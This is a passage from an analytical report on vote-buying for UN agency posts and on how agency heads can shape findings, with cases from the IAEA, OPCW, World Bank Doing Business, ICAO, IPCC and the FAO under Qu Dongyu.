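Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that US aid to a country rises by 59% and UN aid by 8% when the country joins the Council. They used data for many countries over several decades and compared each country with itself in other years, to remove the effect of fixed differences such as location or colonial history. A typical developing country gained about $16 million a year in US aid, and about $45 million in years when the Council was prominent in the news and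 a vote was presumably worth more.

The timing supports the idea that donors were paying for influence. Aid rose in the year a country was elected to the Council, stayed high during its term and fell soon afterwards. A general improvement in relations with the US is a less likely explanation, because it would not normally end when the term did.

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) found similar patterns in lending. *Development aid and international politics*, which covers 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, found that elected Council members received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. *Global horse trading*, which covers 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, found that elected members were more likely to have an IMF programme, and found some evidence that their programmes carried fewer conditions.

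All three studies concern benefits for states that hold a Council seat. They do not show that anyone paid for votes in the elections for those seats, let alone in elections of agency heads. But they make such payments more believable, because they suggest that powerful governments are willing to use aid and multilateral loans to influence votes in international bodies. The finding about IMF programmes also makes China's charge about WIPO somewhat more plausible, since it points to political influence over the loans Chen mentioned.

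Elections of agency heads are much harder to study than Council votes. Council members usually vote by show of hands, so researchers can check whether a country that received more aid also voted with the donor. The ballot for an agency head is secret, so researchers cannot match a rise in aid to a country's vote. The FAO also offers no obvious comparison group, because every member votes in the same election.

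Allegations of inducement are easier to test at agencies where a smaller body nominates the head. The WHO's and UNESCO's boards and WIPO's Coordination Committee have publicly known members. A researcher could test whether the countries represented on these bodies receive more aid or loans from a candidate's government in election years than at other times, and whether the difference is larger than for countries not represented. The increase in WHO contracts before the 1993 vote is the same kind of evidence, but it comes from a single election and lacks the comparison with countries outside the board.

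Such a study could easily miss real inducements. A government needs to win over only the undecided members. If it doubled its aid to five of the 34 members of today's WHO Board and left the rest unchanged, average aid per member would rise by about 15%, assuming all members had received the same amount before. A single road or hospital can change aid to a small country by more than that. Contested elections are also several years apart, and the government under suspicion is often a different one each time, so the data would accumulate slowly. Payments to individual delegates, like the contracts of 1993, would not appear in aid statistics.

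## How can an agency's head shape what the agency finds?

A government has more reason to buy an agency's top post if whoever holds it can influence the factual conclusions the agency publishes or declares. A poor ranking can deter investors, and a critical inspection report can lead to sanctions.

An agency's head can order staff to change or delay a finding. The agency may also never look into the question, or its head may dispute outsiders' findings. Each leaves different evidence. When staff change a finding, an earlier draft often survives, and a delay shows up in the dates. If the agency never looks, there may be no document at all. Disputes with outsiders are public, but many are legitimate, because an agency's head is entitled to disagree.

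The best-documented cases outside the FAO come from five organizations, and only the World Bank and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) are specialized agencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are independent treaty bodies that work with the UN. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a panel that the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. Their heads do not all have the same powers, but the powers that matter for findings are broadly these:

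| Power | How it can affect findings | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing senior staff | Decides who directs the work | Existing contracts, and governments' claims to particular posts |
| Choosing what to examine | Leaves some places or questions unexamined | The mandate and budget that members approve |
| Clearing publications | Holds a report back or times its release | Staff who object, and leaks |
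| Choosing data and methods | Raises or lowers a result | Written procedures, audits and published data |
| Wording results | Makes the same facts look more or less serious | Debate among members, and expert reviewers |
| Spending flexible funds | Rewards a country or favours a subject | Auditors and conflict-of-interest rules |

### Appointing staff and wording reports

The IAEA's inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In July 2009 Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, won the election to succeed Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt as the agency's Director General. A few days later Geoffrey Pyatt, an American diplomat in Vienna, wrote in a cable to Washington that the Director General had the final say on appointments down to the level of programme manager. He considered the deputy in charge of inspections the most important person, after the Director General, for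 American aims in Iran, North Korea and Syria. A blogger later reposted the cable (takenouchimari's *US embassy cables* (2013)).

Amano had less freedom to choose his senior officials than this suggests. Several of ElBaradei's officials had recently had their contracts extended, one of them until 2013. Japan regarded the management post as the "American seat", Russia was likely to insist on keeping nuclear energy, and by tradition the head of inspections did not come from a recognised nuclear-weapon state. Amano also needed at least one deputy from a developing country. Custom or politics restricted his choice for at least four of the six deputies. Governments can limit a head's appointments elsewhere too. In *China's Expanding Influence at the United Nations*, Feltman (2020) recalled from his six years as the UN's political chief that the US, Russia, France and Britain had each blocked people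 the Secretary-General wanted to appoint as envoys.

In October 2009, six weeks before Amano took office, the American ambassador, Glyn Davies, reported on their conversations in a second cable, US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA* (2009). According to Davies, Amano thanked the US for supporting his candidacy and said he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, from senior appointments to Iran's alleged nuclear weapons programme. He planned to keep the American head of management and the Finnish head of inspections, Olli Heinonen, whom the US also wanted to keep. He had asked Heinonen whether the agency should change how it wrote its reports on Iran and Syria.

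WikiLeaks obtained the cables, and the remark became public late in 2010. Amano declined to discuss it but told reporters that he would keep basing his reports on facts, according to Fox News' *UN Nuke Chief Attacks Iran's Lack of Cooperation*. The words are Davies's summary of what Amano told him, and an incoming head has reason to flatter a large contributor. In The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court' on Iran*, the nuclear consultant John Large suspected that Amano might have said much the same to other powers. Amano also told Davies in the same conversation that the G77 was right to expect him to be fair-minded and independent.

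The IAEA's tone on Iran changed under Amano. By December 2010 he was telling the agency's board that Iran had not cooperated enough for the agency to confirm that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use, and he spoke of "possible military dimensions". Iran and its allies complained that his language was skewed and that ElBaradei had been more objective. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American think tank, described Amano's approach to Iran as firm. But the Americans had long thought ElBaradei too soft, so the new wording could equally have corrected an earlier bias.

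Iran reportedly complained about language, not about the inspectors' measurements. Large doubted that any Director General could openly bias the inspections, because too many governments scrutinise them. That argument is good for measurements but weaker for emphasis and timing. Ramsey (2011), in *Why was the IAEA’s latest Iran report released now?*, found the timing of the agency's much-discussed November 2011 report on Iran curious, since analysts agreed that most of the content was not new. The timing alone does not show who chose it or why.

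An agency can also favour a member by giving it information before other members. According to another leaked cable, from December 2009, a senior inspections official briefed American diplomats after returning from a nuclear site in Iran. Amano replied that communicating with member states was part of the agency's daily business (AFP, 2010). Other members could judge whether the briefing was routine only if they knew what the agency told each member, and they learned of this one through a leak.

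### Deciding where to look

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had run the OPCW since 1997. Its inspectors check that countries follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2002 the US persuaded the members to remove him, partly because of where he wanted to send inspectors.

*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) describes the American charges against Bustani. The Americans said he had mismanaged the organization's money and had offered his inspectors to the UN bodies responsible for disarming Iraq, although members objected. They also said he had threatened punitive inspections at industrial sites in five countries that had complained to him about finances and verification. If he made that threat, he was abusing the power to choose where to inspect.

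The organization was due to carry out only 55% of its planned inspections that year. The US blamed Bustani's management. He blamed the budget, which he said the US had imposed in 2001 and was too small for the work. If he was right, members can stop an agency from carrying out inspections by underfunding it, whoever is in charge.

Bustani believed that the Americans removed him because he was an obstacle to war with Iraq. He told the New York Times, in an interview that Common Dreams (2013) summarised, that an inspection would have made it obvious that there were no chemical weapons to destroy. John Bolton, the American official who led the campaign against him, denied that motive and said the reason was incompetence. Bustani said Bolton had come to his office and given him 24 hours to resign (Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*).

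Several diplomats supported Bustani's version, including Celso Lafer, a former Brazilian foreign minister. Avis Bohlen's recollection is more telling because she had been Bolton's deputy. The blog Shakespeare's Sister (2005) quoted her telling the Associated Press that Bustani's initiative on Iraq had seemed the "coup de grace". An American official had told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy. Both accounts could be true, and Bohlen's remark implies that the Americans already had other grievances.

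Even if Iraq was the main reason, OPCW inspectors might not have prevented the war. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of chemical weapons, but the invasion still went ahead in March 2003.

The first attempt to remove Bustani failed in March 2002. The OPCW's Executive Council voted 17 to 5 for an American motion of no confidence, with 18 abstentions, but the motion needed the support of two-thirds of all Council members. In April the full Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The Conference required only two-thirds of the votes cast for and against, so he lost his post although fewer than half of the members present had voted to remove him. The Council's motion would also have passed under that rule, with 77% of those votes.

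The US paid 22% of the OPCW's budget. An OPCW official told Brugger that the US had made implicit threats to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. A threat like this can work even when the ballot is secret, because every member suffers if the organization runs out of money.

Bustani took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes for the OPCW and many other organizations. Its *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, found the dismissal unlawful. The Conference had given only vague reasons, and Bustani had not been able to defend himself before an independent body. The judges reasoned that if members could dismiss a head whenever they liked, international officials would be exposed to political pressure. They awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005 and €50,000 in moral damages. They did not decide whether the US had threatened to withhold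 its dues, because the other grounds were enough.

Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the ruling came 15 months after the vote. A head who expects to win such a case may be more willing to defy a large contributor, but by the time of the ruling the members had already been able to choose a successor and change the organization's priorities.

### Keeping information out

ICAO sets safety standards for civil aviation. Taiwan is not a member, though its aviation authority manages airspace that more than 1.85 million flights used in 2019, according to Taipei Times (2025). Critics have blamed Taiwan's isolation on Fang Liu, the Chinese national who was ICAO's Secretary General from 2015 to 2021.

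Members of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) wrote in a letter that cooperation between Taiwan and ICAO had severely diminished under Liu. Taiwan had no access to ICAO's technical meetings or secure platforms, and so missed important safety information. This also limits what ICAO can find, because it loses information that Taiwan's controllers could provide. The letter does not identify any safety finding that changed as a result.

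The evidence against Liu herself is weak. Taiwan attended ICAO's 2013 assembly as a guest of the Council's president, Roberto Kobeh, not of the Secretary General. South China Morning Post's *Sorry, you're not invited* reports that China had asked for Taiwan to be invited in 2013 and that no such arrangement existed in 2016, after an independence-leaning government had taken office in Taipei. Taiwan was still shut out in September 2025, four years after Liu left. China's changing relations with Taipei explain this pattern better than Liu's nationality does, although she could have influenced less visible contacts.

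In January 2020, as the coronavirus spread, ICAO's Twitter account blocked analysts and congressional staff who argued that excluding Taiwan put public health at risk (Axios, *UN aviation agency blocks critics of Taiwan policy on Twitter*, 2020). Its spokesman, Anthony Philbin, told Hong Kong Free Press (2020) that the critics were deliberately misrepresenting the organization and that ICAO was not responsible for the UN's policy on Taiwan. He cited published guidelines on "unconstructive tactics", but the page he linked to contained no such rule.

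None of these reports shows that Liu ordered the blocking. ICAO had also blocked critics of its environmental policies in March 2019, according to the Prindle Institute's *Institutions' Right to Block*, so the practice was not confined to Taiwan. After the State Department and a congressional committee protested, Council president Salvatore Sciacchitano defended ICAO's approach. But he asked Liu, who headed the staff whose conduct was in question, to review whether the approach complied with the UN's social media policies (Axios' *In letter to Congress, UN aviation agency justifies Twitter blocks* (2020)).

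### Changing the data

The clearest case of a changed finding comes from the World Bank. Its annual Doing Business report ranked economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2021 the Bank hired lawyers to find out who had changed data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. They reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen people. Their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), describes the changes almost day by day.

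In 2017 the Bank was negotiating a capital increase with its members, including China. Chinese officials complained to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that China's 78th place in the Doing Business ranking did not reflect its reforms. On 16 October the Doing Business team approved a new edition in which China fell to 85th. China's score had risen, but countries ranked near it had improved more.

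The next day Kim's aides told the team to calculate China's ranking with Hong Kong's data added, which would have raised China to 70th. One of the aides then told the team not to release the report until everyone was "on the same page", so the report was delayed before anything in it changed.

Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive under Kim, took over on 18 October. She rejected the Hong Kong idea for political reasons. The team considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but that would also have raised other countries. The Bank's senior research director suggested publishing the real numbers with a long explanation of China's progress. This would have been a legitimate way to soften the result, because readers could still have seen the ranking.

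Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva and one of the report's founders, worked with the team's managers to find numbers they could change. They looked for numbers that were open to reasonable question and whose change would do the least damage elsewhere. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had the same law, so the team could give China more credit without affecting any other country's score. The managers made three such changes, which added nearly one point to China's score.

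| Version of the ranking | China's place |
|---|---|
| Previous year's report | 78 |
| Version the team approved on 16 October 2017 | 85 |
| Simulation with Hong Kong's data added | 70 |
| Report published on 31 October 2017 | 78 |

An outside reader would have found the manipulation very hard to detect, because each change was defensible on its own and the published ranking was unchanged from the year before. The evidence was in the earlier version and the emails.

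The people involved disputed much of this account. Georgieva said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role (Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*). She and Djankov denied that she had brought him in, but the investigators did not believe them, because emails and the Bank's door records showed that he had worked on the report. Kim said his aides might have misread his wish to be kept informed, and Machen and colleagues found no proof that he had ordered any improper change. They also said they were not accusing Chinese officials of misconduct. Georgieva was by then head of the IMF, whose board reviewed the matter in October 2021 and kept her in office.

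Two years later Djankov, by then a director at the Bank, changed results with no sign that the president's office was involved. The draft 2020 report named Jordan as the country that had improved most. Djankov sent an employee to check Jordan's reforms, and the employee reported that the data were correct. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score until it overtook Jordan's. An internal check had also largely confirmed three reforms in Azerbaijan, but Djankov suspected its government of influencing the people who supplied the data and refused to count the reforms, which lowered the country's score by nearly two points. His suspicion may have been sincere, but he gave the closest scrutiny to the countries whose results he doubted.

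The Bank's staff did not stop any of these changes. Team members thought they could not refuse an instruction from the president or chief executive without risking their jobs. Some had short-term contracts, and their right to stay in the US depended on them. The team also could not always point to a rule, because several of its procedures were unwritten. Team members reported the problem in June 2020, after Djankov had left. The Bank paused the report and promised to correct the figures for the countries most affected, according to the World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020). In September 2021 it published the lawyers' findings and ended the rankings.

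Paul Romer, the economist responsible for the 2017 edition, had earlier raised concerns about how easily people could manipulate the rankings, as he recalled in his *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*. The lawyers recommended keeping the rankings inside the team until they were final, having outsiders audit them, and letting researchers see the underlying data. Keeping the rankings inside the team would have made the 2017 changes much harder, because Kim's aides and Georgieva would not have known that China was about to fall in the rankings.

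### Paid advice and donors' money

The World Bank also sold advice to governments, including on how to improve their Doing Business rankings. Saudi Arabia had bought a great deal of it. In January 2019 Djankov predicted in a speech there that the advice would produce large gains in the ranking, so a good result would prove him right and justify the country's spending. Machen and colleagues concluded that the change in Saudi Arabia's favour was probably meant in part to reward the country for its role at the Bank, including its contracts for advice.

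In this case, Saudi Arabia paid the agency, and an official improved the country's result. This is close to the reverse of what was suspected in the 1993 WHO election, that WHO contracts had bought governments' support. The investigators thought the arrangement could look like "a pay-to-play scheme", and most of the staff they interviewed raised the conflict of interest. The investigators did not find that Saudi Arabia had asked for the improvement in return for its business.

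Donors can also limit a head's control over money by attaching conditions. *China already leads 4 of the 15 U.N. specialized agencies* (Lam and Fung, 2020) reports that China is the only contributor to a UN trust fund for peace and development, and that Chinese officials hold four of the five seats on the committee that advises the Secretary-General on which projects to support. Japan set up a similar fund for human security, but that fund's advisers come from various countries. A government can use a fund like China's to influence what an organization works on without having one of its nationals in charge.

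### Heads who disappointed their backers

On 19 April 2002, three days before Bustani's removal, the IPCC's members replaced their American chair, Robert Watson, with Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. The US had declined to nominate Watson again and voted for Pachauri. Pachauri received 76 votes, Watson 49 and a late Brazilian entrant seven.

A memo sent to the White House in February 2001 included the question, "Can Watson be replaced now, at the request of the U.S.?" The environmental group NRDC's *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002) attributed the memo to the oil company ExxonMobil. The company told BBC News that none of its employees had written the memo and that it had only passed it on. The head of the American delegation said that the US had not been against Watson, and that it was time to give a strong candidate from developing countries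 a chance (CBS News' *U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel*).

The IPCC's findings did not become milder under Pachauri. He said in Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002) that the world needed to go far beyond the emission cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that the Bush administration had rejected. Al Gore had called him the "let's drag our feet" candidate, but in 2007 the two congratulated each other when Gore and the IPCC won the Nobel Peace Prize (Los Angeles Times' *U.N. panel gives the ‘plain facts’ on warming*). The panel's report that year put the probability that humans were the main cause of recent warming at more than 90%, a firmer conclusion than in any of its earlier reports.

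The scientific evidence had grown in the meantime, so Watson might have overseen an equally firm report. The IPCC's chair also has much less control over results than a World Bank manager. Volunteers write the reports, and the 2007 assessment had more than 800 contributing authors and 2,500 reviewers, according to the website Year of AI, so nobody could have quietly changed three numbers over a few days in October.

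Delegates told Physics Today that the Americans' main reason was instead that the IPCC would have less influence in American politics without an American in the chair. If they were right, the US could achieve its aim even if Pachauri left the findings unchanged, because the findings would receive less attention in the US.

Bustani had disappointed his backers too. The US strongly supported his second term in 2000, and Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, praised his leadership in a letter the following year. The convention allows only two terms, so the Americans could not influence him with the prospect of a third, which may be why they turned to dismissal. Even a powerful government cannot always remove a head it dislikes. In 2005, American diplomats discussed with Australia ways to prevent a third term for ElBaradei at the IAEA (US Embassy in Canberra's *NPT Envoy Ambassador Sanders Hears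 Australian Ideas* (2005)), but he stayed until 2009.

A government that buys an election takes a similar risk to someone who buys a secret vote, because the agency's head may not deliver once in office. But the government can at least see what the head does in public, and it can refuse to support another term.

### Does nationality matter?

The OPCW's treaty forbids its head and staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. Feltman guessed that Chinese staff at the UN varied in how well they followed such rules, as did staff from many other countries. Lam and Fung quote Wu Hongbo, a Chinese former head of the UN's economic and social department, as saying that on matters of national sovereignty and security, "we will undoubtedly defend our country's interests". But Feltman also mentions Huang Xia, a Chinese diplomat who became a UN envoy in Africa partly through Chinese lobbying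 and reportedly took care to present himself as the UN's representative, not Beijing's.

The American cables from Vienna contain mixed evidence. Pyatt thought the IAEA's Japanese head of nuclear safety was particularly weak at confronting Japan's safety practices. Pyatt valued the agency's American head of management, who gave the US mission insight into the organization and had hired many Americans, but complained that this official had not always used his influence over programmes and staffing as Washington had hoped.

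A more systematic test would compare one agency's treatment of a country over many years, before, during and after a national of that country ran the agency. The studies of aid to Security Council members used a similar comparison. The results would be harder to interpret here, because countries tend to win senior posts when their influence is growing, and they might have received better treatment anyway.

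Such a test would also miss some of the most important cases. When the World Bank moved China up seven places, its president was American and its chief executive was Bulgarian. According to the investigators, both leaders were worried about the Bank's capital, and China's weight as a shareholder mattered more than anyone's nationality.

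## Did the FAO's findings change under its new leadership?

Qu Dongyu became Director-General of the FAO in August 2019. Under him the agency cut its estimate of hunger in China, avoided blaming Russia for the effects of its invasion of Ukraine on food supplies, and published a livestock report that two of the scientists it cited want withdrawn. Critics also object to how he runs the agency, especially his appointments of Chinese nationals and his dealings with pesticide companies. The FAO's findings and its management should be examined separately, because bad management does not make a published figure wrong.

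### The hunger estimate for China

In July 2020 the FAO and four other UN agencies published their annual report on world hunger. The previous edition had put the number of hungry people at 821.6 million for 2018, according to *New Report Explores High Threshold for Affordable Healthy Diets*, an article from the anti-hunger charity The Hunger Project. The new edition put it at 687.8 million for 2019, almost 10 million more than the revised figure for 2018, Daily Sabah reported. The agencies had therefore cut their 2018 figure by about 144 million. They had new survey data for 13 countries, but China alone accounted for at least 100 million of the reduction.

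The FAO estimates how many people are hungry rather than counting them directly. For each country, it estimates how much energy the average person gets from food, how much this varies between people, and the minimum an average person needs. It then calculates the share of the population below that minimum, assuming that consumption follows a lognormal distribution. It measures variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. It calculates this separately for differences in people's needs and differences in income, and the total is the square root of the sum of the two squares.

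Cafiero, Feng and Ishaq (2020), in *Methodological note on new estimates of the Prevalence of Undernourishment in China*, explained the change on the FAO's behalf. The agency had last measured the income part for China in 1999, using data from 1996, and had used the result, 30.5%, ever since. China's statistics bureau published only averages, and the FAO had tried several times to obtain the household data behind them, without success.

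The three authors combined two other surveys instead. One recorded what people ate in 2011, but only in 12 provinces and cities, which were generally richer than the rest of the country. The other recorded what households in 28 provinces and cities spent on food between 2011 and 2017. The authors divided households in each of the 12 places into ten income groups, which gave 120 pairs of figures for spending and food energy. They fitted a curve to these pairs and used it to estimate consumption in the other provinces and in later years. They estimated the income part of the variation at 16.2% in 2011 and 14.9% in 2017.

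The table shows how much the result of the FAO's formula depends on this one number. The other inputs are the note's figures for 2017: average consumption of 2,981 kilocalories a day, a minimum of 1,883, and 11.3% variation in needs.

| Variation due to income | Share of people undernourished |
|---|---|
| 30.5% (the FAO's old value) | 9.9% |
| 25% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 14.9% (the new value) | 0.9% |

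The FAO reports the last result only as "less than 2.5%", because it does not consider its method reliable below that level.

The new value is rough. Food spending explained only about half of the differences in food energy between the 120 groups. The survey of what people ate also recorded averages of about 1,300 to 1,800 kilocalories in the 12 places, all below the FAO's minimum, so people probably under-reported their meals. The FAO used this survey only to measure inequality, but that measure would be wrong if rich and poor people under-reported to different degrees. Still, the true value would have to exceed 19% to bring the estimate back above 2.5%, and be about twice the new value to restore the old estimate.

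Other evidence made the old estimate hard to believe. When pollsters asked people in China about their experience of going without food, the answers implied that 1.9% were severely food insecure in 2016–18. The World Bank's estimate of extreme poverty in China fell from 7.9% in 2011 to 0.6% in 2016.

There is less evidence that independent experts accepted the revision. IFAD's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2020* (2020) describes it as an improvement in accuracy, but IFAD was one of the report's publishers. The Hunger Project, which did not publish the report, treated the revision as a correction and pointed out that hunger in the rest of the world was still rising. Nobody outside the Chinese government could repeat the calculation with the full household data. Cafiero and colleagues had said it was crucial to check their result before the FAO adopted it. But their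 note cites a web page they consulted on 13 July, the day the hunger report came out, so outsiders could not have read the finished note beforehand.

The revision came in Qu's first year and reflected well on China, his country, which is a reason to check it. But the FAO also revised other countries' estimates when it received new data. Uzbekistan's statistics committee complained about the country's figure at a meeting in December 2019, and the FAO recalculated it as 2.6%, according to Kun.uz (2020). India later obtained a revision after sharing a new household survey, Businessworld reported. For China, the FAO did not rely on the government's household survey, although the Chinese disease control centre helped run one of the two surveys the FAO used.

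Qu may have wanted the revision done quickly, but the data would justify a large reduction under any director-general. His two predecessors had kept using an inequality figure from 1996 through two decades of rapid growth.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the FAO published an analysis of the war's risks to food supplies on 11 March. According to The Edge Singapore, the FAO estimated that Ukraine might leave 20% to 30% of its crop area unplanted or unharvested that year, and that even a moderate fall in supply could leave about 8 million more people hungry. A paper for the FAO's Council later that month, *Impact of the Ukraine-Russia conflict on global food security and related matters* (2022), said the war had produced a "massive, and deteriorating" challenge to food security.

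These documents are hard to reconcile with an accusation by Daniel Runde of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. In 19FortyFive's *Did The U.S. Get Rolled Again at the FAO?*, Runde wrote that the FAO initially called the invasion a "special military operation", as Vladimir Putin did. He repeated the charge in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune (2024) but attributed the phrase to Qu. Neither article cites a document or a speech. In *Extraordinary Meeting of the G7 Agriculture Ministers*, Qu (2022) spoke of "the war in Ukraine" on 11 March and supported the UN Secretary-General's efforts to end it. If the FAO ever used Putin's phrase, it had switched to "war" within about two weeks of the invasion.

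Some of the FAO's titles were more cautious. The analysis of 11 March referred to "the current conflict", which became "the war in Ukraine" in an updated version in June, according to FAO's *Briefing Notes*. The change came after Western members had pressed the agency. But another FAO note had already used "war" in its title on 25 March, so there was no general ban on the word.

Qu avoided blaming Russia. A Foreign Policy article, excerpted by CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, said he was silent about the Russian blockade that kept millions of tons of Ukrainian grain off the market. But he criticised the restrictions on Russia, warning on 25 March that "sanctions are a double-edged sword". This emphasis matters even if every forecast was sound, because governments trying to restore grain exports need to know what is blocking those exports. Qu was right that the war was not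 the only cause of high prices. The FAO's food price index had reached a record in February, 21% above its level a year earlier, as ReliefWeb noted, and most of that month came before the invasion.

The most serious allegation, from leaked documents cited by The Diplomat, is that the FAO's management blocked an analysis that could have hurt China's interests by drawing attention to a coming rise in maize prices before China had bought what it needed. If this is true, the FAO withheld a finding for one member's commercial benefit. The article does not identify the analysis or the person who blocked it. The FAO published its own risk analysis 15 days after the invasion, so the block may have caused only a short delay, but even that could be valuable to a large buyer. If prices rose by $20 a tonne during the delay, a buyer of 5 million tonnes would save $100 million by ordering early. Comparing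 the date of the draft with the dates of China's orders would show whether the allegation is plausible.

Western members wanted the FAO to report regularly on the war and to say who had started it. The Council held a special session on 8 April at the written request of 43 members, though China opposed it. According to FAO, Qu told the session that the war would raise prices for consumers and put the next harvests at risk, but that the world could still avoid a food crisis on the scale of 2008. The European Union condemned the invasion and added that Russia had already been restricting fertiliser exports before it.

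According to a draft FAO report, the Council voted 23 to 4, with 16 abstentions, to adopt a decision proposed by France and the US. The decision condemned Russia's aggression and told Qu to monitor its effects closely, with regular and comprehensive analysis. China said this politicised the FAO's work. The 23 supporters were less than half of the 49-member Council, so Qu was not alone in his reluctance to take sides.

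In May, Qu told the UN Security Council that conflict was the greatest driver of hunger and that the war had revived concern about food and energy prices (Qu). The Council's decision may have led to more frequent analysis, but it did not get him to give the Western account of the war that its sponsors wanted.

A scholar quoted in Macquarie University's *Who's to Blame for the Global Hunger Crisis?* (2022) said that China prefers the heads of international agencies to be technocrats who stay out of high politics, and that from China's point of view Qu could fight hunger best by doing so. On this account, Qu could have stayed neutral without instructions from Beijing. But neutrality also suited China, so his conduct is consistent with his having followed instructions too. One test would be to compare it with what the FAO said after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when a Brazilian led the agency,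 although that crisis threatened the world's grain supply less.

Xinhua's *FAO chief economist calls for global cooperation on food security* (2026) reports that the FAO's chief economist, Máximo Torero, listed renewed restrictions on Black Sea grain shipments among the main risks to food prices. The article does not identify who imposed them. It also reports that Torero praised China for diversifying its imports and keeping its market open, but Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and had an obvious reason to include that praise.

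The FAO's silence about Russian responsibility was largely Qu's choice. Apart from the unconfirmed maize allegation, there is little sign that he changed the agency's estimates of the war's effect on food supplies.

### The livestock report

The best-documented errors in an FAO finding since 2019 concern diet and emissions, and have little to do with China. In December 2023 the agency published *Pathways towards Lower Emissions*, in which it concluded that healthier diets could cut emissions from the world's food system by only 2% to 5%. Paul Behrens of Leiden University and Matthew Hayek of New York University, whose research the report cited, asked the FAO to retract it. In their letter, they reconstructed how the agency reached this range (Behrens and Hayek, 2024).

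The FAO began with a 2017 study by Behrens and others, which covered 37 countries with 64% of the world's population. If everyone there followed their government's dietary advice, emissions would fall by 0.19 to 0.53 billion tonnes a year. The FAO divided these figures by 64% of the food system's emissions of 16.5 billion tonnes, which gives roughly 2% and 5%. It then appears to have chosen 4% as a midpoint and applied it to projected livestock emissions of 9.06 billion tonnes in 2050, for a saving of 0.36 billion tonnes.

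The FAO divided the savings estimated in the 2017 study by a total of 16.5 billion tonnes. That total included emissions from clearing land, processing food and disposing of waste, which the study had left out. The study also measured savings against diets in 2011, whereas the 2050 projection assumed that people would eat much more meat, so following the same advice would save more by then. And the study had subtracted the emissions from growing extra fruit, vegetables and nuts, which do not belong in an estimate of livestock emissions. All three mistakes led the FAO to underestimate how much eating less meat would reduce emissions.

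Behrens and Hayek also objected to using national dietary advice at all. Much of it ignored the environment, and some had changed since 2016. Spain, for example, now recommends zero to three portions of meat a week. They preferred an estimate in the journal Science that a shift to plant-rich diets would save 3.1 billion tonnes a year.

Leiden University's *Academics requesting retraction of FAO report that misrepresents their research* puts the FAO's estimate at 6 to 40 times below the scientific consensus. That probably exaggerates the effect of the errors alone. Scaling the FAO's 0.19 to 0.53 billion tonnes from 64% of the world's population to all of it gives about 0.3 to 0.8 billion, which overlaps the bottom of the IPCC's range of 0.7 to 8 billion. Much of the remaining gap comes from the difference between following official dietary advice and giving up most meat. The mismatched totals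 and years are still mistakes.

Neslen reports in *Scientists Criticize UN Agency's Failure to Withdraw Livestock Emissions Report* that the FAO's chief scientist, Beth Crawford, called the 2050 forecast "a rough estimate". She said the agency had used national advice because there was no global database of dietary preferences, and that outside scientists had reviewed the report and supported its conclusions. She did not address the double counting or the mixed years. The FAO had promised a technical exchange of views, but Behrens and Hayek said they got only an invitation to a webinar where they could type questions. More than 20 scientists later wrote to complain that the FAO had neither revised nor withdrawn the report.

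Complaints about the FAO's livestock work are much older than Qu's leadership. The Guardian's *UN Farming Unit Stifled Methane Emissions Research* interviewed about 20 current and former officials, most of them anonymously, who said that between 2006 and 2019 managers had weakened one report, suppressed another and kept critical staff out of meetings. Henning Steinfeld, who led the agency's livestock analysis, said meat lobbyists and diplomats had urged senior managers not to fund work on environmental damage. The trouble began after a 2006 FAO report attributed 18% of global greenhouse gas emissions to livestock.

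The FAO lowered its estimate of that share to 14.5% in 2013 and more recently to about 11.2%. Some outside studies put the share at 20% or more. The FAO's livestock development officer, Anne Mottet, attributed the changes to better data and methods and denied any particular pressure from the industry. A falling estimate does not prove interference, and the FAO made the first large cut before Qu arrived.

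Pressure from meat-producing countries and companies explains this record better than Chinese influence does. Qu is still responsible for how the FAO has handled the complaint since 2024. The World Bank at least promised to correct its Doing Business figures after staff reported the changes, though people had altered that data deliberately.

### Chinese officials and outside oversight

Qu raised the number of Chinese directors at the FAO from two to six, according to DW's *China. Power. Food* (2024), a summary of a German television investigation. One of the six heads crop protection, which includes pesticides. The Diplomat found that Chinese officials also held senior posts dealing with data. Six directors may not be many for a country that was already the FAO's third-largest contributor in 2019. To judge that fairly, we would need the number of directors from other large contributors, which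 neither article gives.

The investigation's evidence about junior staff is more troubling. China pays the salaries of some of its nationals who work as junior officers at the FAO. Other governments do the same, but Chinese tender documents required these officers to report regularly to the Chinese embassy in Rome and stressed "political ideology". These terms conflict with the principle that international civil servants take no instructions from governments. The documents do not show what the officers reported or whether they influenced any publication.

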